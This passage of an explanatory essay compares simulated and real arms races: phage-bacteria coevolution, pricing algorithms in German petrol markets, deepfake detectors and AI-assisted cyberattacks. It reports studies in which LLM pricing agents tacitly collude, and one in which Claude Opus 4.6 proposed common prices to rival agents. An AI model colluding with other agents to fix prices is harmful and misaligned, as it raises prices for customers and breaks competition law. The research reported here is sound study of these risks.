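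Few of the changes made to real AI systems resemble blind mutation. Quantization and learning from limited samples introduce changes that nobody chose, but most changes to weights, prompts and software are deliberate. The Core War runs are closer to this deliberate editing than Tierra's random bit flips are, because a language model edited the warriors. But that model never received the results of its warriors' battles, whereas developers can study test results and customer complaints before they release the next version.

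Simulations with fixed rivals are partly realistic, because nobody can recall every copy of an open-weights model, and developers often return to an old model instead of building on its derivatives. A defender may therefore face old models for years, just as a Core War warrior faces earlier champions. But the owner of an old model can give it a new prompt and better tools, so a rival with fixed weights can still adapt.

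## Bacteria and viruses in the laboratory and in soil

To test whether a contained arms race predicts an open one, researchers can run the same competitors in both settings. The vending experiments nearly did this, but the model changed along with the setting. Biologists have made the comparison with a soil bacterium and a virus that kills it. Kumar and colleagues cite microbial communities as an example of many populations adapting at once.

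The bacterium is *Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25, which came from a sugar beet leaf. The virus is a phage, meaning that it infects bacteria. It multiplies inside a cell and has to burst the cell to reach the next one. Bacteria can become resistant by changing the surface molecules that the phage attaches to, and phages can respond by changing the fibres they use to attach.

### Two patterns and a test that separates them

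In arms race dynamics, bacteria evolve to resist more and more kinds of phage, and phages evolve to infect more and more kinds of bacteria. In fluctuating selection, both sides keep changing, but without a lasting direction. Phages adapt to whichever bacteria are common, which favours rare bacteria until they become common, much like the cycles in rock-paper-scissors. The range of phages that bacteria resist can also widen and narrow repeatedly.

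Biologists tell these patterns apart by freezing samples during an experiment and later exposing bacteria from one date to phages from earlier and later dates. This time-shift test resembles the replays against saved opponents that Cliff and Miller proposed for computer simulations. The invented figures below show what share of the bacteria from week 3 might resist phages from each week.

| Phages from | Arms race | Fluctuating selection |
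|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 95% | 30% |
| Week 2 | 85% | 50% |
| Week 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Week 4 | 25% | 40% |
| Week 5 | 10% | 20% |

In the arms race, the bacteria keep their old defences, so they do best against the oldest phages. Under fluctuating selection, they do best against phages from their own week, because they lose some old defences and have not yet adapted to later phages.

A researcher who had saved phages only from weeks 3 to 5 would see resistance fall in both columns and could not tell which pattern was occurring. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* notes that fluctuating selection can look like steady escalation over a short period.

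### The same pair in broth and in soil

In test tubes of nutrient-rich broth, this bacterium and phage go through an arms race. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) describes how new resistance mutations spread through the bacteria, then new mutations restored the phages' ability to infect them, and this cycle repeated for 200 to 250 bacterial generations.

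In a 2011 study in *Science*, Pedro Gómez and Angus Buckling put the same bacteria and phages in soil. Some containers held sterile soil, and others held soil with a natural community of microbes. Every few days they measured how well the bacteria resisted the phages and how well the phages infected the bacteria.

In *Evolution outside the lab*, Waters reports that the bacteria and phages evolved about as fast as they had in the earlier test-tube experiments, but the bacteria did not become steadily more resistant, nor the phages steadily more infectious. The bacteria resisted the phages of their own time but lost their resistance to the first ones.

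The likely explanation is that resistance reduces fitness more in soil than in broth. Koskella and Brockhurst report that bacteria that evolved resistance in broth were as fit as their non-resistant ancestor, while those that evolved it in soil were 36% less fit.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose resistance reduces a bacterium's offspring by a fraction $c$, and phages kill a fraction $p$ of the bacteria that lack it. Resistance is then worth having only if

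$$p > c.$$

If resistance lowers fitness by 36%, selection favours it only when phages kill more than 36% of the unprotected bacteria. If resistance doesn't lower fitness, any risk is enough. Once a type of phage has disappeared, $p$ is zero for the defence against it. Bacteria can keep that defence if it doesn't lower their fitness, but selection will remove it if it does. Defences can therefore accumulate in broth, while bacteria in soil tend to lose the old ones.

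Adding the natural community of microbes made no substantial difference. Someone trying to make the test-tube experiment more realistic might well have added competing species first and missed the change that mattered. Buckling told Waters that even this soil was not completely natural, because it held only some of the common soil bacteria. In the wild, the bacterium and phage would also meet other phages and single-celled predators.

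### Arms races that slow down in the laboratory

In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall, Scanlan and colleagues found that even in broth, the arms race slowed over time while fluctuating selection became more important. After about 250 bacterial generations, the range of phages that bacteria could resist stopped growing, and so did the range of bacteria that phages could infect.

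Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. The altered surface molecules that protect bacteria perform their normal functions less well, and phages that infect many kinds of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. A shortage of useful mutations is a less likely cause. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that some populations did produce bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium, yet average resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values.

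A researcher who stopped after 200 generations could have concluded that the escalation would continue. Biologists have found that generalism has disadvantages in many other systems, so Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally give way to fluctuating selection.

The slowdown in the Core War runs may have a different cause, because their fitness formula does not explicitly penalize generality. Versatility may still put a warrior at a disadvantage, since a turn spent on one tactic can't be spent on another, but nothing in the scoring makes that disadvantage resemble the one a real system would face.

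Some pairs of bacteria and phages barely have an arms race. In early experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, coevolution stopped after between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new bacterial defence followed by a phage that overcomes it. Each time, the bacteria evolved a resistance that the phages could not overcome. Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that many years of laboratory cultivation may have limited how well both the bacteria and the phages could adapt. If so, the choice of competitors determined how long the race lasted, without any change to the environment.

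### Shaking and feeding the soil

Soil also keeps bacteria and phages apart. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, tested whether this separation affects how the two coevolve. They left some soil undisturbed, stirred some with a spatula every day, and shook some continuously in water. Each treatment had six populations with phages and six without. The researchers then tested bacteria from day 9 against phages from the start of the experiment, day 9 and day 14.

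In the undisturbed and stirred soil, bacteria were most resistant to phages from the same time, as expected under fluctuating selection. In the shaken soil, resistance and infectivity both rose over time, as in an arms race. Gómez and colleagues explain that shaking brings bacteria into contact with more phages, which makes broad resistance more valuable. In the simplified calculation, shaking raises $p$.

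Their computer model partly supports this explanation. When infection was unlikely, mixing shifted the bacteria from fluctuation towards an arms race. When infection was more likely, the bacteria followed an arms race pattern with or without mixing. However, the simulated phages always evolved towards infecting a wider range of bacteria, so the model did not reproduce fluctuation in both bacteria and phages.

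Shaking soil in water may also release nutrients, and the researchers regularly moved these populations to fresh soil and water. To check whether nutrients explained the result, they added broth to unshaken soil. The bacteria became more numerous and more resistant on average, but the phages became scarcer and the fluctuating pattern remained.

In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) grew the same pair in test tubes, in either rich broth or broth with a tenth of the nutrients. They found clear signs of an arms race in five of six populations in the rich broth, but in only two of six in the poor broth. Someone relying on this experiment would have wrongly predicted that adding nutrients to the soil would start an arms race there too.

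The fitness bacteria lose by being resistant and their contact with phages may still matter, even though the prediction failed. In Lopez Pascua and colleagues' mathematical model, extra nutrients favour an arms race because resistance reduces fitness less and populations are larger. In soil, extra nutrients reduced the number of phages, so contact probably rose less than it did with shaking, which a forecaster who knew only the nutrient levels would have missed.

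Another soil experiment raises doubts about the speed of coevolution. *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil* (Gómez, Bennie and colleagues, 2015) found no strong evidence that phages evolved in soil without added nutrients. Only about 2% of the bacteria resisted the original phage, and resistance to later phages was no higher. When the researchers added an artificial version of the sugars and acids that plant roots release, bacteria became much more resistant to phages from the same time, and phages died out in four of six populations. The researchers suggest that their soil may have had fewer nutrients than the soil in earlier work, or that less mixing during sampling may have reduced contact between bacteria and phages.

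### Four years of leaves

Bacteria and phages do not necessarily follow the same pattern outside the laboratory. For *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere* (2022), Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues collected leaves from eight horse chestnut trees in an Oxfordshire park once a year for four years. They isolated 3,072 bacteria and tested each against phages collected from the same tree in each of the four years. Only 163 of the bacteria (5.3%) were susceptible to any of these phage samples.

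Bacteria from the last two years tended to resist older phages better than more recent ones, which resembles an arms race. Phages from the same two years infected bacteria from the distant past less well than bacteria from their own time, which resembles fluctuating selection. Earlier work on these trees had found the same difference between bacteria and phages within one growing season. Dewald-Wang and colleagues extended the study to four years partly to see whether the bacteria would also show fluctuation over a longer period, and on the whole they did not.

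The study cannot show that lineages evolved in these ways, because it compared whole communities of bacteria and phages, in which new strains may have arrived while others disappeared. Old phages may also have weakened in storage, which would make bacteria look more resistant to past phages than they really were, although the result was similar without the oldest phage samples. Among the three most common groups of bacteria, only *Pseudomonas* showed the arms race pattern.

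More varied opponents do not have a consistent effect either. Dewald-Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Betts and colleagues in which greater phage diversity moved bacteria from fluctuating selection to an arms race. But in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) compared one type of phage with two and concluded that diversity constrained the arms race. Adding lineages to a simulation may therefore make it more realistic without making it clear which pattern to expect.

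In the 2011 experiment, the bacterium and phage coevolved rapidly in soil, as the same pair had in broth, but the direction of change was different. Not every later soil experiment has found rapid coevolution. AI simulations may also fail to predict the direction of change, since they often differ from deployment in both the competitors and the environment. The results still support a conditional pattern prediction that broad defences are more likely to accumulate where they have few drawbacks and attacks are frequent.

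### Costs and contact among AI systems

Some drawbacks of broad resistance have plausible counterparts in AI. A filter that checks messages for more kinds of attack may run more slowly and block more harmless messages. An assistant trained to resist more forms of manipulation may also refuse more honest requests. Keeping other defences may have almost no drawbacks. For example, code may run just as fast after a programmer fixes an error in it. Such defences could accumulate even after attackers stop using the tricks they block.

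The 36% loss of fitness in soil can't be used to estimate how much a defence would reduce an AI agent's performance. Developers could measure that by giving an agent the same ordinary tasks and computing budget with and without the defence. They would need to repeat the test as they added defences, because bacteria in broth lost more fitness as their resistance became broader. Developers can also archive a defence and restore it later, while bacteria that have lost a resistance must evolve it again or acquire the genes from elsewhere. Old attacks might therefore be less useful against software than against bacteria, provided that developers have kept the defence and notice that they need it.

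AI systems also differ in how often they meet adversaries. An intrusion detector on a public server may face attacks all day, while an agent that schedules meetings inside a company may rarely meet an adversary. Core War is more like the shaken soil, because every match puts the warriors in one small memory. Contact is constant and there is no explicit penalty for generality, so based on the bacterial results, one would expect the rise in generality that Kumar and colleagues found. The bacterial results give less reason to expect it in AI systems that seldom meet a rival or that incur a heavy penalty for each extra defence.

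Movement between populations is harder to apply to AI. Koskella and Brockhurst report that arms races sped up when less than about 1% of bacteria or phages moved between populations in each generation, because the newcomers brought useful variation. Above about 10%, the populations became so alike that the advantage disappeared. AI developers also exchange weights, data and code, but there is no obvious equivalent of 1% per generation. A company may replace a model once a year and its prompts every day, and one downloaded model may end up in thousands of products. It is therefore unknown whether this exchange is closer to the level that speeds up an arms race or the level that makes populations alike.

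## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Economists have compared simulated sellers with German petrol stations that began using pricing software. This comparison is looser than the biologists', who could put the same bacterium and phage in broth and in soil. Pricing is a mixed-motive interaction, because two sellers compete for customers but both earn more if prices stay high. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement, each expecting the others to respond to a price cut.

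### How a pricing program learns

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that dates from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the profit that will follow if the program charges price $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses well afterwards. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

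$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate in the row for $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount factor $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15, $\delta$ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. The program earns 0.3 and moves to a situation whose best estimate is 5.2. The new evidence is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, so the estimate rises to about 5.04.

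The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it might never try a price it has underestimated. These random choices become rarer over time and eventually stop.

### High prices in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two such programs sell similar products that each cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price in a single round, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would have charged about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices covering slightly more than that range, and they stored only the two prices from the previous round, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

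Each session ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. By then the programs were charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues measured profit gains on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit) and found gains of 70% to 90%, depending on the settings. In their main experiment, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

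Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first earned less than if it had left its price alone. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

Programs that gave less weight to future profits also charged less, as one would expect if the threat of later punishment were keeping prices high. The profit gain was only 16% when the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.35, but it rose slightly as $\delta$ fell further, which the theory does not predict.

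### Why matching a price cut can keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations serve a town that buys 10,000 litres a day whatever the price. Each sells 5,000 litres at a margin of 10 cents a litre, for a daily profit of €500. One station then cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 8,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents, for a daily profit of €640. It earns the extra €140 a day as long as the other station does nothing.

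If the other station matches the cut, they split the customers equally again, but each makes only €400 a day. If the rival takes a week to respond, the station that cut its price gains €980 in that week and then takes almost ten days to lose that much. If the rival responds after one day, the station that cut its price is €60 worse off by the end of the third day. If software matches the cut within an hour, the gain is about €6 and the loss over the rest of that day is about €96.

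An owner who expects the other station to match a price cut quickly therefore has little reason to make one, even if the two owners have never spoken. But matching does not explain how prices became high, since one station has to raise its price first and risk losing customers until the other follows.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. A pricing program there can get its rivals' prices almost immediately, as the simulated programs could. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

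Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Two of the four researchers, the economists Robert Clark and Daniel Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked at four markers:

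- how often a station changed its price in a day;
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's change;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

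Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having a better manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a decision at headquarters does not depend on any one station's manager. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

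The increase depended on competition. Stations with no competitor in their postcode area did not raise their margins significantly after adopting the software. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, these stations should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with areas where none did.

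In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues looked more closely at areas with two stations. Margins there did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

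That is a plausible reading, but the programs cannot have learned entirely the way the simulated ones did. Even a station that changed its price every five minutes would make only about 105,000 decisions in a year, an eighth of what the simulated programs typically needed. Clark and Ershov report that the real software first trains on historical data, which could have shortened the learning period. Managers may also have taken months to trust the software or adjust its settings.

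The researchers observed prices but not the software that set them, so they could not tell whether a station's program used Q-learning, another learning method or a fixed rule such as "match any cut at once". They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, notes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If competing stations had the same supplier, the design of its software could have kept their prices high even if their programs learned nothing about each other. Clark and Ershov themselves raise the possibility that competitors could coordinate through shared software.

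Some of the adopters may also be misclassified, because a station can change its pricing habits for reasons other than adopting an algorithm. Such errors would usually make the difference between adopters and other stations look smaller, so they cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work by Musolff and colleagues, who found a phenomenon in Amazon data similar to the one in the petrol market.

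### What keeps the simulated prices high

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether the simulated programs punish price cuts at all. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs merely fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable. In the second case, a program that experimented more would cut its price and earn more.

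Several results favour the second explanation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, describes simulations in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses programs that had too little memory to carry out a threat but still reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reused the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. The original finding held up. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival almost always cut its price too, and in 92% of pairs the forced cut was unprofitable.

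But when they forced a program to raise its price, which should have benefited its rival, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then returned to where they had been. In 914 pairs, the programs' tables led from every one of the 225 possible situations back to the same price or cycle of prices. Prices in those pairs would return after a change in either direction, so their return is not evidence that one program was punishing the other.

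The programs also mostly failed to respond to a real threat of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with an opponent that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it. The researchers also calculated the most profitable strategy against each program's actual partner. That strategy would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, so the partner's responses did not make the most profitable deviations unprofitable, and the programs had stopped experimenting before finding them.

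Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further, which is hard to explain if prices only drift back to a resting point. However, a program's table can return prices to their usual level indirectly, so a temporary fall in prices is weak evidence of punishment. Calvano and colleagues also found that in about half the pairs in their main experiment, the programs were playing best responses to each other along the path they followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their result is compatible with this finding, because the best plan may require several deviations in a row, while the earlier check for best responses, as they understand it, considered one deviation at a time.

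They trained their main set of programs for a fixed two million periods, with regular resets that the original study did not use. When they retrained five pairs under the original rules, the possible improvement shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, and longer training might reduce the figure again. Still, the test with a forced increase shows that a price war after a cut does not by itself prove that a program is punishing its rival.

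Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the forecasts differ. A seller that punishes price cuts should keep doing so against a new rival, while high prices that depend on two particular tables may collapse when either seller changes its software.

### New partners and unlike rivals

Both research teams tested the programs with new partners that had trained in the same way. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but with learning still on, it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the later study, with learning off, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

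One objection is that Q-learning is too slow for real markets, since 850,000 periods of five minutes each would take about eight years. The usual reply is that companies could do most of the training in a simulation before releasing the program, as the developers of Go programs do. This reply is weaker for pricing programs because much of what they learn concerns one partner, while a Go program can use what it has learned against any opponent. Calvano and colleagues also point out that prices begin to rise long before training is complete, so a company would not have to wait the full eight years to see some effect.

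Another objection is that the simulated sellers all used the same algorithm. In the original study, sellers with different costs still kept most of the gain, but Calvano and colleagues left open what would happen if sellers learned in different ways. This gap is important because the 2025 survey found little evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning methods in every pairing, including each method against itself. The sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one won all the customers. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, a method that favours options it has seldom tried. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum.

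Q-learning programs, by contrast, kept 77% of the possible profit gain even when Calvano and colleagues made the products interchangeable. Competing algorithms therefore do not always produce high prices. A forecaster needs to know which algorithms the sellers use, which the German data do not include.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market as the Q-learning programs. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods.

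A few words in the instructions changed how far prices rose. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When one agent had the first version and its rival had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price.

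The researchers also tested why the agents avoided price cuts. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The effects are small, and the researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes, but the shifts in opposite directions suggest that concern about price wars influences the price. This is more direct evidence of strategy than the Q-learning experiments provide.

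In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive 1.47, so the behaviour was not limited to an early model.

However, differences between the sellers often reduced collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones prioritised immediate profit.

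| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program with learning off | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
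| Five patient agents | 3% |

The larger and smaller models kept prices high because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Variety among AI systems therefore does not always protect customers. It protected them more when the sellers had different goals, information or ways of learning than when they differed only in size.

Bichler and colleagues found that how a company connects a model to the market can also reverse the result. In their market with identical goods, agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set one price each period kept prices high. Other agents saw a summary and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose probabilities that a program used to draw prices. When two of these agents competed against each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this effect.

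All these agents could communicate only through prices, but agents in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, had other ways to reach their competitors. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This is closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion, and competition law already covers such agreements between people.

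Evidence from real markets is thinner. A 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The study covers AI pricing in general, and growing firms may be more likely to adopt new software. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but in January 2026 Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

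### Direction, mechanism and size

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in Germany. The prediction could have failed, because economic theory was divided. In some models, better demand forecasts tempt sellers to undercut each other more often, which makes collusion harder. There was also no increase where only one of two stations adopted an algorithm, which fits the idea that high prices require suitable behaviour from both sellers.

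The simulations were not strictly a forecast, though, because the German price data run from 2016 to 2018 and Calvano and colleagues published their study in 2020. Assad and colleagues also knew of that work and looked for the patterns the simulations had produced. The match would be more impressive if somebody had named the petrol market, the expected change and the delay beforehand.

The evidence on the mechanism is mixed. German stations began matching price cuts faster, as the punishment account suggests, and the year's delay is consistent with the software learning. But the stations did not change how they responded to price increases, whereas most of the simulated programs in the later audit responded to an increase by cutting their prices. The real stations behaved more like the two stations in the worked example than like the Q-learning programs. A programmer could have written that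 behaviour as a rule, so the field data do not show that the software discovered it.

The simulation did not predict the size of the increase in German margins. In the audited pairs, the average price before the forced cut was 1.775. With a cost of 1 and a competitive price of 1.473, the margin was about 64% above the competitive one. German margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted a pricing algorithm. These figures are of the same order, but the simulated one depends on a demand formula that nobody fitted to petrol, and German margins may already have been above the competitive level in 2016. The German estimate also changed between drafts. For areas where both of two stations adopted, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28% in their first draft and 38% in the draft of December 2020.

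Competition authorities could learn much more about the mechanism by examining the software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of which stations use which product. An authority with access to the programs could then test each one against rivals it had not faced before, force the rival's price up as well as down, and calculate whether undercutting would be profitable. If a program punished only price cuts, and did so even against new rivals, the case for learned or programmed deterrence would be strong. If prices fell as soon as a program faced a new rival, replacing the software at a few stations might lower prices for a while.

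## Automated systems that have met outside the laboratory

In petrol pricing and several other fields, automated systems already meet rivals that no experimenter picked for them. Detectors face fakes from all over the internet, AI agents attack company networks, and bots have edited the same Wikipedia articles for more than twenty years. In each case, one can compare what a simulation would have led people to expect with what happened.

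### Deepfake detectors in the field

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to pass as genuine. Developers have mostly trained and tested deepfake detectors on collections that researchers produced by applying a few known techniques to selected footage.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on material that people had come across on 88 websites. Journalists and others had submitted much of it to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, because they suspected it was fake. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, some fake and some genuine.

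The scores below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of fakes from genuine items. Each score in the first three score columns is the average of three open-source detectors for that type of material. For the third column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Material | Original test data | Online material from 2024 | After further training | Best commercial detector |
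|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for the three video detectors give an average fall of 41%. One audio detector with near-perfect earlier results scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' low estimate for trained human analysts. The commercial audio score is probably too high, because the team sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide whether a recording was fake. But people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed.

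The detectors did worse than one might have expected from the Core War results, in which warriors with varied practice coped well with unfamiliar opponents that stayed fixed. A video file is also a fixed opponent, and nothing in the study suggests that the people who made these fakes had tuned them against these detectors. But the detectors' training material was much narrower than what circulates online, and further training on varied material helped a great deal with audio, which fits the Core War finding about varied practice. Because the training and test items both came from 2024, this is little evidence of how well the detectors would handle the next year's fakes.

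The fall in scores may be only partly due to an arms race between forgers and detectors. Newer techniques explain some of it. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, and further training narrowed that gap to about 5%. But even after further training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, and image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them. People who add music to a clip may be trying to attract viewers rather than evade detectors. Companies also improve their generators because customers want better pictures, which would make fakes harder to spot even if nobody built detectors.

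The study also changed two things at once, because its fakes were newer than the original test data and came from the internet instead of a laboratory. A time-shift test, like those biologists use on bacteria and phages, could separate the effect of age from that of setting. Researchers had already published collections of circulating fakes in 2021 and 2023 for video and in 2022 for audio, so they could test one detector on fakes from several years. If the detector did well on fakes that circulated before its release and steadily worse on later ones, the main problem would be obsolescence, but if it did badly on all of them, the main problem would be the laboratory material. Neither result would show that forgers had changed their methods because of detectors, which coevolution requires.

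In 2026, deepfake detectors still do much worse in the field than in the laboratory. In tests for *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), eight leading detectors fell from 99% on a laboratory collection to 69% on real-world data. The paper attributes the drop to obsolescence and to training material that lacks the filters, watermarks and scrolling comments of real social media. Training on its more realistic collection improved performance on unfamiliar material by 10%. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which compares named commercial products with other image detectors, calls the evidence on real-world performance "consistently discouraging".

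Meanwhile, scores on standard tests keep rising. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of this progress to detectors learning the quirks of a collection instead of the signs of forgery. Sceptics make a similar complaint about simulations, that a closed test can reward skill at the test. Some developers now update their detectors continually, as in the system that *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes. If forgers start checking their work against such systems before publishing it, detection will become a much better example of an arms race than it was in 2024.

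### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Kumar and colleagues said their ideas might transfer to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades. Based on simulated arms races, one would expect new strategies to appear, as parasites did in Tierra although Ray had written none. One reason to run such contests is to discover dangers before they arise outside the simulation.

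In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining cheap models with software that security teams use to test their own defences. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none were novel, and they exploited known weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency also thought the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

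One likely reason is that real attackers can choose their victims. A Core War warrior has to survive the champions it is given, so a trick that fails against them is useless. An attacker who meets a well-defended company can try another one.

Suppose a familiar method works on 2% of targets, and a new method would work on 20% but cost $50,000 to develop. The new method saves money on every success, and the table shows how many successes it takes to recover the development cost.

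| Cost per attempt | Familiar method works on | Cost per success, familiar | Cost per success, new | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | $5,000 | $500 | about 11 |
| $5 | 2% | $250 | $25 | about 222 |
| $5 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $25 | about 10 |

The figures are invented, but they show that cheaper attempts can make developing a new attack less worthwhile, because repeating an old one costs so little. New attacks become attractive again if defenders fix the old weakness, as in the last row, or if AI also makes development cheaper. With attempts at $5 and development at $2,500, the answer in the second row would return to about 11. A simulation in which every opponent has already fixed the familiar weaknesses would therefore predict new strategies too early.

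The NCSC's account may also understate how much is new, because new, quiet attacks are less likely to appear in incident reports than old, noisy ones. The NCSC describes current attacks as noisy and easy to detect, and warns that this could change if future tools are stealthier.

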